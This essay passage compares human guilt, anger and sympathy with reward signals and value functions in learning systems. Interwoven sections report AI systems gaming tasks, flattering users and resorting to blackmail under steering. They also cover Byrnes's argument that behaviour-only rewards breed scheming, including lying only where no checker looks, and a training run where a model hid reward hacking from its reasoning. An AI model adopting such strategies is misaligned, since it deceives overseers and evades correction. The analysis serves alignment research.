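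The fourth case is the hardest to capture with a score based on Ana's own payoff. She lost nothing, so the −5 must come from caring what happens to Ben. Even then, one number can't separate her compassion for Ben from her indignation at Carl. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) lists pairs of emotions that a scale from bad to good can't tell apart. Anger responds to a slight to oneself and indignation to a broken norm. Guilt concerns an act, while shame concerns the whole self.

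Anger also depends on why the other person acted. Righi and Silva Júnior (2025), in *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, tested a theory in which anger is a way of bargaining for better treatment. The theory supposes that each person gives another person's welfare a certain weight, w, and helps when

w × b > c

Here b is the benefit to the other person and c is the cost of helping. Suppose Ben's help would have been worth $50 to Ana. If he stayed home to avoid $10 worth of trouble, then w × 50 was no more than 10, so his weight on her welfare is at most 0.2. If helping would have cost him $200, his weight could be as high as 4, and his absence shows very little about how much he values her. Ana loses $50 either way, but the theory predicts that she will be angrier in the first case.

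Equity theory, a rival view, predicts the opposite, because Ben gains more by staying at home in the second case. Earlier experiments in five industrialized societies and among the Shuar people of Ecuador had supported the bargaining theory. Righi and Silva Júnior repeated them with 225 Brazilians and found the same pattern. Anger rose with the victim's loss, fell as the offender's benefit rose, and was stronger when the offender had singled the victim out. The participants were mostly women and highly educated, and they judged imagined offenses in short scenarios.

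The theory also explains why a good apology reduces anger. The apology shows that the offender will give the victim's welfare more weight in future. Ana has still lost the $50, so a score of the loss would stay the same.

### When an outcome feels worse than expected

In the happiness equation, prediction errors about money help explain how people feel. Researchers have also asked whether prediction errors about feelings help explain what people do. An emotion prediction error is the difference between how an event feels and how the person expected it to feel. Four experiments with 1,016 participants compared how well emotion and reward prediction errors predicted punishment.

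In the first, 364 people played an online version of the Ultimatum Game, where rejecting an unfair split costs both players their money. Some participants decided for themselves, and others decided for an anonymous player. In each round, they predicted the offer and how they would feel about it. They then saw the offer, reported how they felt and decided whether to reject it. They reported feelings by clicking on a grid with one axis for pleasantness and the other for arousal.

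The odds of rejection were about 3 times as high when an offer was one standard unit lower than predicted, and about 7 times as high when a feeling was one standard unit less pleasant than predicted. The reward and emotion errors were strongly correlated (0.80 within a person), but a model with both explained the choices better than one with reward errors alone. It also did better than models in which people valued each extra cent less than the one before, so the effect of feelings was not just due to the diminishing value of money.

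Unexpected feelings predicted punishment better than unexpected money did. But when the researchers left expectations out and used only the offer and the feeling it caused, the offer was the better predictor. A second experiment, with 228 people, confirmed the advantage of unexpected feelings over unexpected money. A third, with 73 people in a laboratory, used choices in which participants received the same payment whether or not they punished the other player. Unexpected feelings still predicted punishment there, but no better than unexpected money did.

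The fourth experiment compared 205 healthy people with 146 whose answers to a questionnaire suggested a risk of depression. The second group used reward errors about as much as the first but relied much less on errors about feeling, and they punished very unfair offers less. This suggests that people can rely less on one signal without relying less on the other, although the questionnaire did not diagnose depression.

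*Emotion and prediction errors*, a December 2025 commentary by Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues, mainly questions whether the prediction error adds anything to the feeling itself. It discusses a later experiment in which Heffner and colleagues recorded brain waves and found separate signals for the two kinds of error. When the analysis included both the feeling and its difference from expectation, only the feeling predicted behavior. One explanation is that people's reports of how they feel already include their surprise. Otherwise, the feeling alone may be enough to predict behavior.

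A smaller study found a different ranking. In *Distinct neural computations scale the violation of expected reward and emotion* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 43 people played a version of the Ultimatum Game in a brain scanner, and reward errors predicted punishment more strongly than emotion errors did. It isn't settled which signal matters more, but there is better evidence that feelings predict social choices in ways that the amount of money does not.

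Even so, these experiments cover only part of what the promise cases require. A grid of pleasantness and arousal partly separates anger from sadness, because anger is more arousing, but it does not capture who is to blame. Guilt and embarrassment could fall on the same point. Vollberg and colleagues suggest measuring other components of emotion, such as appraisals and the urge to act, and cite evidence that how relevant something is to a person affects learning regardless of whether it is good or bad.

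### Fitting and accurate

People can ask whether an emotion is justified as well as how strong it is. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call an emotion fitting when its object really has the features that matter for that emotion. Fear is fitting if there is danger, and guilt is fitting if the person has done wrong. An emotion can also be the right kind but the wrong strength, as when someone is furious at a friend for arriving two minutes late.

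D'Arms and Jacobson distinguish whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is good to feel it. A cruel joke may be funny, so amusement fits it, even though it would be wrong to laugh. A feeling can also be useful without being fitting. *Guilt in Response to Blame from Others* reports that people sometimes feel guilty because someone else blames them, even when they hardly blame themselves. Suppose Ben wrongly remembers that Ana promised to help him and is upset with her. Ana might feel guilty and smooth things over, but her guilt would not be fitting, because she made no promise.

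If Ana expects an evening with Ben to be worth 3 and it usually turns out to be worth −1, her value estimate is wrong by 4. Now suppose Ben blames her every time they meet for things she hasn't done, and each meeting has a score of −5. Her estimate settles at −5, which is a correct forecast. Dread would also be fitting, since something unpleasant is coming. Guilt would not be fitting, because she has done nothing wrong, yet her estimate would be the same if she deserved all the blame.

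A value estimate, much like dread, can be wrong about what will happen, but it can't be wrong about blame as guilt can, because being blameworthy is not the same as being likely to suffer. Someone could reasonably criticize the reward for punishing an innocent person, but that criticism requires a standard of innocence that neither the reward nor the estimate contains.

People also disagree about when moral emotions fit. *The Moral Psychological Justification of Anger* argues that anger is justified when it comes from an unmet desire for equal recognition and unjustified when it comes from a desire to be superior. Ana might be angry with Ben because he broke a promise he would have expected her to keep, or because she thinks her time matters more than his. Her loss, and perhaps the strength of her anger, would be the same in both cases. The article also discusses Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher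 who objects to anger more generally because she thinks it involves a wish for the offender to suffer in return.

Zare applies a similar test to the emotion representations found in language models, using four standards that other researchers proposed for deciding whether a model represents a belief. The evidence is strongest for use, meaning that the representation affects what the model does. Changing the activity of emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 altered how often the model flattered users, gamed its tasks or resorted to blackmail. Zare thinks the standard of accuracy has no direct counterpart, because there is no fact for an emotion representation to get right. The closest equivalent is whether the state is appropriate to the situation, which she regards as a question about norms.

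This may separate facts from norms too sharply. Whether Ana made a promise is a question of fact, even if whether it was wrong to break it is a question about norms. Researchers could accuse a model of a mistake it did not make and see whether its representation of guilt becomes more active. If it did, the response would be unfitting on any view of promises. The test would show whether the representation responds to responsibility or only to blame.

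### Value combined with a model of the world

A defender of the comparison can object that a value function involves more than a number. It assigns each value to a situation, and the description of that situation can include who promised what, who failed and who was hurt. An agent with a world model, like that of a model-based learner, could then use the values to choose the responses that guilt and anger prompt.

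The invented values below illustrate this.

| Ana's next step | After she let Ben down | After Ben let her down |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | −5 | −5 |
| Apologize | −1 | −6 |
| Ask the other to make up for it | −8 | −2 |

Ana apologizes in the first case and asks for something in the second, although saying nothing is equally bad in both. Her world model keeps track of who did what, and she uses the values to choose a response. The complaint that a score only makes an act rarer therefore applies to model-free learning and to the updates that train a policy, but not to an agent that plans with a detailed picture of the situation. The combined system can also be wrong in something like the way guilt can. If Ana's world model mistakenly includes a promise, she will apologize for breaking it.

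Sotala supports a version of this view, pointing out that appraisals group events that have nothing physical in common. The death of a parent and the birth of a child may both cause sadness if a person sees each as the loss of something valued. A learner can use this grouping to decide which situations to treat alike. Failing to help with a house move, leaking a secret and not repaying a loan look different, but an agent that recognized all three as breaches of trust could apply what it learned from one to the others.

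Engineers have built appraisal into software agents. Li and colleagues describe EMA, a model that keeps updating its assessment of progress toward its goals, outside threats and the gap between what it expected and what happened. The results affect whether the agent keeps, changes or abandons a goal. Another system, PsychSim, includes beliefs about other agents and weighs conflicting goals by their perceived social consequences. These systems show that a program can use more than one kind of evaluation when it decides. But their designers chose the appraisals in advance, so the systems are not evidence that a learned value function would learn such distinctions by itself.

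Suppose Ben would never find out that Ana was the one who let him down. If her reward covers only her own payoff, saying nothing has a value of 0 and apologizing has a value of −1, so she keeps quiet. But someone who feels guilty may want to put things right even when nobody else knows. To account for this, the defender needs a reward that depends on how Ben fares or on whether Ana has done wrong, and a better world model can't supply that.

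The other difficulty is that people don't always plan before they feel guilty. Moors and colleagues report that most appraisal theorists also allow a quicker route, in which something familiar brings back an earlier appraisal. The recalled appraisal may be a whole pattern, such as "my fault, bad for someone else, can still fix it," rather than just an overall sense of bad. If these theorists are right, even a habitual emotional reaction keeps several pieces of information that a single stored value would merge. A defender could propose storing several values for each situation, but the theory would then no longer be about one score.

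### Separate scores and written criticism

Some training systems do use several scores. OpenAI described one, called rule-based rewards, in 2024. A language model checks each reply against short statements, for example that a refusal contains an apology, that it judges the user, or that it acknowledges the user's distress. The system then adds the results to an ordinary reward model's score:

total = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

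Here r is the reward model's score, each φ measures how true one statement is of the reply, and each w is that statement's weight.

Suppose a distressed user asks for something dangerous. One reply refuses and acknowledges the distress but lectures the user. Another refuses without a lecture but ignores the distress. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that both replies start with r = 1, and that the first loses 2 points for lecturing and the second loses 2 points for ignoring the distress. Both then total −1.

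The engineers can see which reply had which fault, and they can raise the weight on acknowledging distress if they think compassion matters more. This improves on comparisons that record only whether a rater preferred A or B, and not the rater's objection. But the policy learns from the total. It becomes less likely to write either reply, and the size of the update does not depend on whether the fault was condescension or neglect. Giving each component its own critic would keep the forecasts separate for longer, but training would still have to combine them to decide how to change the policy.

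Written criticism keeps more information than a single score. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Engineers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Reward models can also write criticism, and in 2025 DeepSeek described one that writes principles and a critique of each reply before it gives a score.

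Unlike a score alone, a critique can identify who would be hurt and what the fault is, and the rewriting step turns it into a correction. A critique can also be mistaken about its object. The criticism that a reply mocks the user's stammer is unfounded if the reply does no such thing, just as Ana's guilt over an imaginary promise is unfitting. Written criticism therefore comes closer to a moral emotion than a reward score does on the fifth condition of the working test, moral content.

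Much of this advantage depends on how engineers use the text. If they train the policy only on the score that follows the critique, the policy receives one number again. If they train it on rewritten answers, it learns what a better answer looks like, but the critique may be absent when the finished model replies to someone. A model that critiques its drafts while it works can use the critique, though it has to write more text for every answer. That critique also comes before the user has read the reply, so it can't take the user's reaction into account. Ana apologizes after Ben has spent the day carrying boxes alone, and his response can show her whether the apology was enough.

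## Where the moral content of the signal comes from

A value function predicts whatever reward it learns from, so it can lead Ana to apologize to Ben only if her reward depends on how he fares or on whether she has done wrong. In the case where Ben would never find out who let him down, keeping quiet was worth 0 to her and apologizing was worth −1. Now suppose an honest explanation is worth 4 to Ben, and Ana's reward includes half of whatever he gains or loses. Apologizing is then worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 to her, so she apologizes. Her learning rule and her picture of the situation are the same as before, and only the 0.5 weight on Ben's gains and losses is new. People and machines get such weights in very different ways.

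### Learning to win for someone else

In 2016 Patricia Lockwood's group tested whether people learn from others' gains in the way they learn from their own. In a brain scanner, participants learned which of two symbols more often led to a reward. As in the later study of psychopathic traits, they played for themselves, for another person or for nobody. The prediction-error rule also described their choices when they played for the other person, but they learned more slowly than when they played for themselves.

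A slower learner needs more evidence to form the same preference. With hypothetical learning rates of 0.4 for oneself and 0.2 for the other person, three wins in a row raise a symbol's value from 0 to 0.78 for oneself and to 0.49 for the other person.

Part of the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, tracked prediction errors only when the other person stood to gain. Enjoyment of picking the right symbol doesn't easily explain this, because it should be much the same in all three conditions, whoever gets the reward. More empathic participants learned faster for the other person, and their response in this region was more selective.

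A later study, *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning* (2021), found a different pattern. Young people who rated themselves higher on understanding others' feelings did better at winning for someone else (a correlation of 0.30) but had lower learning rates when playing for that person (−0.26). The two results are compatible, because a high learning rate can make a person overreact to bad luck. If the better symbol pays off 75 percent of the time and the worse one 25 percent, a person who has learned both values correctly will value them at 0.75 and 0.25. After two unlucky losses, a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the better symbol's value to 0.19, below the worse one, and the person switches. A rate of 0.2 lowers it only to 0.48, and the person stays.

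A learning rate is therefore a poor measure of how much someone cares. The correlations are also modest. The two studies support the simpler claim that another person's gain can act as the r in the prediction-error rule, with a strength that varies from person to person.

That strength also changes with experience. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (2024) reports three studies and a control study in which people saw how someone else reacted to others' pain. Participants became more empathic after watching an empathic stranger and less empathic after watching a callous one. Both their ratings and their brain activity changed, and people whose ratings rose were more willing to give up time to help another person.

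If Ana spent her days among people who didn't mind broken promises, her 0.5 might fall to 0.2. Apologizing would then be worth −1 + 0.2 × 4 = −0.2, and she would keep quiet. The experiments suggest that people learn part of the human reward from one another. But they did not follow people for years, so they don't show that the people around someone have such a lasting effect.

### Sympathy

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed in 2024 that this concern has a built-in core. In his view, evolution gave the brain a reward function that marks pain as bad, eating when hungry as good, and dozens of other things as good or bad. He thinks one part of it is a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that responds to how other people seem to feel. In 2025 he divided the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person seems like a friend or an enemy and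 whether that person's feeling is directed at oneself.

| | The other person's feeling is about something else | The other person's feeling is about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure is pleasant, their suffering unpleasant | Approval Reward: their liking is pleasant, their disapproval unpleasant |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering is pleasant | Provocation Reward: picking a fight is pleasant |

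Suppose Ana sees Ben struggling with a wardrobe. Her brain associates the scene with the strain she would feel in his place, and because Ben is a friend, the circuit produces a negative reward. She takes one end of the wardrobe, the strain on his face eases, and her discomfort stops. Her brain now stores a higher value for helping Ben. Byrnes adds that the body's arousal on noticing someone multiplies the reward, so it is stronger when that person seems important.

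Byrnes also argues that ordinary value learning can't explain why people feel sympathy at a distance. He compares it to fear of spiders. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for the belief that one is somewhere in the room. The belief could take on a negative value because it resembles the sight, but without further negative reward, learning would shrink that value toward zero. With a learning rate of 0.5, a value of −8 would shrink to −4, −2 and −1 as the person sat with closed eyes and nothing happened, yet people stay uneasy. Byrnes concludes that the reward signal itself responds to the belief, which is why hearing of a friend's misfortune keeps hurting even when the friend is in another country.

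On Byrnes's account, sympathy does not reliably lead to kindness. Suppose Ana gets a reward of −3 for watching Ben struggle, −1 for helping him and 0 for turning away. A learner with only Sympathy Reward would turn away. Byrnes thinks people often do this, for example by avoiding thoughts of someone who is suffering or by persuading themselves that the person is fine, unimportant or an enemy. He finds it harder to explain why anyone attends to a friend in trouble. Part of his answer is that people like to be seen as compassionate. If looking callous gives Ana a reward of −2, turning away becomes worse than helping, so she helps. Anxiety can also keep a person's attention on something they would prefer to ignore.

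One objection to Byrnes's theory is that people feel sympathy for their enemies. In the Red Cross's *People on War* survey in Afghanistan, 65 percent of respondents said they would save the life of a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them. Byrnes replies that a person can seem like an enemy at one moment and a friend a second later, depending on which of their features come to mind. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since nobody has yet found the neurons that would register friend or enemy. When a reader suggested experiments to test several of his explanations, Byrnes answered that he could probably account for either result. His proposal is therefore best treated as a detailed guess, but it is useful here because it specifies what a reward would have to respond to in order to produce something like sympathy.

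### Approval

Approval Reward accounts for more of what people call conscience. Ben's anger at Ana is unpleasant to her because it is about her, and his gratitude is pleasant. Byrnes uses this to explain why people want credit, fear blame and want to follow the norms of people they admire. Because the reward responds to thoughts, Ana gets a faint version of the same signal when she imagines how she would look to Ben, even if he isn't there. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day. He calls the pleasant version pride.

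This lets him explain guilt over something nobody will discover. Ana may be certain that Ben will never know, but the situation resembles earlier ones in which somebody found out. He compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't escape doesn't remove the anxiety, at least not immediately.

Many people would say this isn't guilt, because Ana feels bad about breaking a promise regardless of Ben's opinion. If the people she admired came to think that only fools keep promises, Approval Reward would make her proud of breaking them, but guilt would remain, at least as long as she believed she had done wrong. People seem to respond in both ways. Byrnes says that approval can lead people to care about nearly anything, including baggy jeans, and can produce flattery and cover-ups as readily as honesty.

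Norm enforcement raises a different problem. A person may criticize a liar to look honest, but this earns approval only if observers already take such criticism as a sign of honesty. Approval Reward could keep the practice going without explaining how it started. Byrnes suggests that it starts with ordinary conflicts. If one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi, and their parents must choose one, the sisters get angry because each is making the other's evening worse. People who see many such quarrels learn that anger at a behavior means opposition to it, and criticizing a liar can then show that one favors honesty. Byrnes admits that he has not worked out every step.

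### Rewards that respond to thoughts

A person who plans to betray a friend and then drops the plan may feel guilty, even though there was nothing for anyone to see. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that human social rewards depend partly on the person's own thoughts, while nearly all the rewards engineers use are "behaviorist", meaning that they depend only on visible actions or the state of the world. Video game scores and reward model outputs are both behaviorist. Curiosity rewards are a rare exception in AI, because they depend on what the system already knows.

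The difference matters because punishing lies looks the same from outside as punishing only the lies that get caught. Suppose a system gains 2 by lying in a report and loses 10 when a checker catches the lie. The checker reads every formal report and no informal ones.

| Situation | Honest report | Lie, with a penalty only when caught | Lie, with a further penalty of 4 for intending to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
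| Formal report | 0 | −8 | −12 |
| Informal report | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If the penalty is for being caught, the best policy is to lie only in informal reports. A learner that can't tell the two kinds of report apart will value a lie at the average, −3, and be honest in both until it learns the difference. Penalizing the intention to lie makes honesty the better choice in both kinds.

Engineers might hope to solve this by setting traps, in which a lie seems safe but a checker is watching. Byrnes doubts that traps would change the system's goals. He imagines a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. If a riot kills the guards and leaves the gates open, the prisoner will walk out. His punishments taught him which attempts fail, but he still wants to leave. Byrnes expects a capable AI trained on visible behavior to end up "scheming," which means acting cooperatively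 while looking for a chance to do serious harm undetected.

Byrnes calls his argument "not airtight," since training often misses the policy with the highest reward. In the example, a system that avoids all lies never finds out that informal ones are rewarded. If early penalties first strengthen a general reluctance to deceive, and that works well enough, later training may never replace it with a more calculating habit. Byrnes replies that occasional successful lies would keep rewarding the more calculating habit, and that an agent able to plan could work out the advantage of such lies without trying them. How far this applies to language models is uncertain. Byrnes says that much of their good behavior comes from imitating human text, which people's concern for approval has already shaped.

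His distinction also applies to guilt itself. A reward for visible behavior can meet the working test's condition of moral content only where somebody is watching and judges correctly. A reward based on thoughts can meet it only if the thoughts it penalizes are actually wrong, and guilt sometimes penalizes thoughts that aren't, as when people feel guilty about harmless fantasies.

### Praise and blame as messages

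People also supply one another's rewards directly, by praising and scolding. The psychologist Mark Ho and his colleagues showed that a learner who simply seeks as much praise as possible misreads what the person giving it is doing.

A 2019 paper compared two ways to teach with rewards and punishments. A teacher could use them as reinforcement, choosing amounts so that the learner collects the most reward by doing what the teacher wants. Or a teacher could use them as communication, praising a step to indicate "yes, like that" and expecting the learner to work out the goal. Participants taught a simulated learner, for instance a dog that had to walk home along a path without trampling a garden. Across three sets of experiments, people were strongly inclined to use feedback as communication.

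Maximizing a teacher's signals can lead a learner away from what the teacher wants. Suppose a teacher gives a dog +2 for each step toward the house and −1 for each step back, and the house is three steps away. Going straight home earns 6 points. Stepping forward and back earns 1 point each time, so after seven rounds the dog has 7 points and is still at the start. A learner that maximized its total would never go home. Each signal was accurate about the step it followed, and a learner that asked what the teacher wanted would have understood that it should go home.

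A child could make the same mistake when learning morals from a parent. Suppose a parent scolds a child mildly for hitting her brother and praises her warmly for saying sorry. If the scolding is worth −1 and the praise +2, a child who only tried to maximize the total would keep hitting him and apologizing. Most children understand that the praise was for making amends and that the parent would prefer no hitting at all. To understand this, the child needs some idea of what the parent values and why, as well as a record of how the parent reacted.

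This affects how to interpret the scores a reward model gives a policy. A rater who prefers the reply with an apology may mean that the conversation called for one, but training turns that preference into a reward for apologizing. Ho's experiments used simple tasks and artificial learners, so they don't show how professional raters think. But if raters also use their choices to communicate, a policy that maximizes the score is treating a message as a reward.

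Someone who feels guilty may apologize to make Ben's anger stop, which is a reaction to the punishment. They may instead take his anger as evidence that he has a real complaint, in which case they will check whether the complaint is true and may decide that it isn't. The test from the last section, accusing a model of a mistake it did not make, would distinguish these two responses in a model.

### Moral rewards written by hand

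According to Byrnes, nobody yet knows how to build Approval Reward. Most machine learning systems get no reward from another party's welfare unless someone writes it into the reward function, as some researchers have done.

Jiminy Cricket, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2021, was an early attempt to give the signal moral content. It is a set of 25 text adventure games. Such games often give points for theft or violence, so an agent that learns only from the score learns to steal. Hendrycks and colleagues labeled thousands of morally significant events in the games by whether each was good or bad, whether it affected the agent or others, and how serious it was. These labels are closer to appraisals than a single score is.

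The researchers then gave agents an "artificial conscience," a language model trained on everyday moral judgments. When this model classified an action as immoral, the program subtracted a penalty from the action's estimated value before the agent chose. If stealing a lamp has a value of 5, asking for it has a value of 3 and the penalty is 10, the value of stealing drops to −5 and the agent asks for the lamp. With this method, the agents took fewer immoral actions and made nearly as much progress in the games.

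The penalty acts at the moment of choice, which a discarded critic can't do. But the agent's own estimate for stealing is still 5, and without the conscience it would steal. If the conscience were damaged, the agent would behave worse than patients with adult-onset brain damage, who mostly still reject selfish wrongs. An engineer could instead subtract the penalty from the reward during training, which would make the stored value of stealing itself low. In either case the moral content comes from the people who wrote and labeled the training judgments, and the conscience handles new cases only as well as its classifier does.

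In work published in 2023, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi had simple learning agents play repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with each agent learning from a reward based on a moral theory instead of its own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table uses illustrative payoffs and assumes that the partner repeats its previous move.

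| What happens | Payoff to learner, partner | Selfish reward | Utilitarian reward (sum of payoffs) | Equality reward | Rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Learner cooperates, partner defects | 0, 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner defects, partner cooperates | 4, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The equality reward is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the payoffs to their sum. The rule-based reward penalizes the learner for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and is zero otherwise.

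All three moral rewards, unlike the selfish reward, favor cooperating with a cooperator, but they differ when the partner defects. The utilitarian learner gets 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so it keeps cooperating and the partner gets the whole payoff. The equality learner gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects, and the pair stays at the lowest total payoff. The rule-based learner has no reason to prefer either action. Tennant and colleagues found in simulations that the choice of moral reward affected whether pairs ended in cooperation, mutual defection or exploitation.

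These learners all use ordinary value learning but behave differently because their designers chose different formulas for the reward, r. Each formula shares a weakness that philosophers already recognize in the moral theory behind it. The rule-based reward comes closest to guilt, because it depends on what the learner did to a partner who had treated it well. If the learner defects and its partner defects in return, only the unprovoked defection counts as wrong.

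Tennant's team later used the method to train a small language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with either the utilitarian or the rule-based reward. They showed that this training could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other games of the same kind. Anyone can read the formula and see what it rewards, which is an advantage over a reward model. But the formula covers little, because it relies on the designer having labeled the two moves "cooperate" and "defect". Outside such games, a system would first have to recognize that forgetting Ben's move and leaking Ben's secret are both defections, and the formula can't do this because it takes the labels as input.

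### Training on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so it seems engineers could give them a reward that depends on their thoughts. Google analyzed one of its training runs to estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning. It also looked for reward hacking, where a model takes shortcuts to a high score without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

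Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

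If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model took silently rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. That drop of about 10 percent is much smaller than the 61 percent drop in wording, so the model probably also said less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. Anyone who judged the training by the model's reasoning alone would have thought it was going well.

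In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model's silence about hacking. The evidence that it also caused the additional shortcuts is weaker, because a model may get better at finding shortcuts during any training that rewards passing a test. The run was also small and, according to Google, not part of any production model.

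By Byrnes's definition, a penalty on written reasoning still depends on visible behavior, because the reasoning is text that the model produces. Changing what it writes can be easier than changing what it does. In the lying example, a penalty of 4 would apply to the words "I will deceive them" instead of to the intention. A system could avoid the penalty by leaving out those words and still sending the false report.

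People can escape guilt in a similar way, by telling themselves that Ben had plenty of other help, but this takes some effort and can fail when they see him carrying the boxes alone. In Google's run, a shortcut that the model didn't mention and the tests didn't catch led to no later penalty, so nothing brought the matter up again.

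## When learned feelings and learned scores can be trusted

Google's training run kept rewarding shortcuts that nobody noticed. People's moral feelings can stay mistaken in a similar way if the people around them approve of the wrong things. Philosophers have long argued about when to trust moral intuitions, the judgments that come quickly and feel compelling although people can't say how they reached them. Peter Railton and Joshua Greene disagree about this, but both think people learn many of these intuitions by forming expectations and correcting them, so their arguments also apply to learned scores.

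### The lawyer and the siblings

Railton (2014) used his view of affect as a flexible learning system to challenge the idea that intuitions are fast, automatic, push-button reactions. His main example is a fictional defense attorney in a murder trial. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, retells the case before responding to it.

The attorney has given the jury very strong evidence, but she senses that she isn't reaching them. At first she can't say why. The feeling grows until she gives up her usual detached manner, which the jurors had found cold, and speaks to them from conviction, and she wins the case. Her feeling drew on a wider range of past experience than she could have listed at the time, and she acted on it only after weighing it against her own reasoning. It resembles a good learned critic's estimate, which drops partway through a task, before the final result.

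Railton also reinterprets Haidt's story about Mark and Julie, adult siblings who have sex once, use several forms of birth control, and feel closer afterward. When people keep condemning the siblings but can't say why, Haidt calls it moral dumbfounding. Railton replies that the siblings were reckless even though it ended well, because they were playing Russian roulette with their relationship.

His point can be put in terms of expected value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an episode improves a relationship by 2 in four cases out of five and ruins one worth 50 in the fifth. Its expected value is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 50 = −8.4, and one lucky outcome of +2 doesn't make that estimate wrong. People who condemn the siblings may be responding to a risk that they can't put into words. But that would only partly justify their condemnation, because a bad gamble is foolish without necessarily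 being immoral, and most people who condemn the siblings think they did something worse than take a risk.

Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, adds evidence that learning from experience goes beyond repeating what worked. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, its brain replays routes, especially through the parts the rat visited least, and begins to construct shortcuts the rat has never taken. Railton thinks people similarly simulate situations they have not lived through. Following the philosopher David Hume, he describes sympathy as a simulated experience of someone else's point of view, which would let a person learn from another's loss without suffering it.

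Over several years Railton also polled his ethics students at the University of Michigan, who answered anonymously on keypads. Besides the usual trolley cases, he asked about two new ones in which nobody touches the victim.

| Case | What the bystander would do | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley from five people toward one | About 80% say one should |
| Footbridge | Push a man into its path to save five | About 75% say one should not |
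| Beckon | Wave a man onto the track, where his body stops the trolley | 60–70% say one should not |
| Wave | Wave five workers off the track, which also leads another man to step onto it | 70–90% say one should |

If people objected only to using physical force, Beckon should seem acceptable. Railton then asked students how they would feel about a roommate who had acted this way in each case. Most said they would trust the roommate less after Footbridge or Beckon, but not after Switch or Wave. He suggests that people judge an act partly by asking what kind of person would do it. He calls the polls only suggestive, and students could instead distrust the roommate because they already think the act is wrong.

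### Good cases and a good trainer

Greene accepts that learned intuitions can be very good. He argues that learning good ones requires a representative set of cases and a trainer, not necessarily a person, whose feedback matches the values of the people who will judge the result. For example, learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean, but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. An instructor must also know which fish are worth catching, which depends on whether the aim is tasty fish or sustainable ones.

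To show what happens when the trainer is bad, Greene imagines a rat whose favorite food contains a slow poison that it can't detect. The poison builds up and eventually kills the rat, but every meal until then is pleasant. If a meal brings a reward of 1, the stored value of eating settles at 1 and the prediction error falls to 0, so learning stops. The rat predicts perfectly how its next meal will taste. The fault lies in the reward, which doesn't reflect the harm from the poison.

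A rat that plans would also eat the poisoned food, but a warning could stop it. It already represents what follows from eating, so if it understood English, someone could tell it that the food was deadly. If death counts as −100, the value of eating would fall from 1 to −99 and the rat would stop at once. A rat with only stored values has no way to represent this information, and Greene imagines it ignoring the warning. To stop it, someone who knew about the poison would have to add a substance that makes the rat sick. If the first sickening meal counts as −3, a learning rate of 0.5 moves the value of eating from 1 to −1, and the rat stops.

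Greene also distinguishes between how flexible an intuition is while a person is acquiring it and how flexible it is when they use it. Years of varied experience may shape an intuition, but at the moment of decision the person has whatever reaction those years produced. People can override their horror at pushing the man off the footbridge, but they can't make it disappear. Greene compares intuitions to a camera's automatic settings and deliberation to its manual mode. A reviewer suggested a better comparison would be a camera that adjusts its automatic settings according to which photos its owner keeps. Greene agrees, but notes that those settings are still fixed at the moment the owner takes a picture.

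Thinking for longer doesn't necessarily help. A person who doesn't know which of their feelings are misleading may settle on a compromise between good and bad evidence, or follow the bad evidence because it feels stronger.

Railton's rats are grounds for an objection, because an intuition that comes from simulating possibilities is closer to planning than to a stored value. Greene grants that some intuitions may come from unconscious models, but replies that these are also hard to change on the spot. If English grammar changed tomorrow, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong to people who knew about the change.

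### Where Railton and Greene disagree

The lecture slides *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* wrongly summarize Railton's 2014 paper as making no mention of limits. Greene quotes a passage from it in which Railton warns that intuitions will be poor if the experience behind them is "impoverished, unrepresentative, or biased." Railton and Greene both accept the two conditions, but they disagree about how often people's moral intuitions meet them and about what moral philosophy is for. Greene thinks its main purpose is to settle moral disputes, which is where he expects intuitions to fail.

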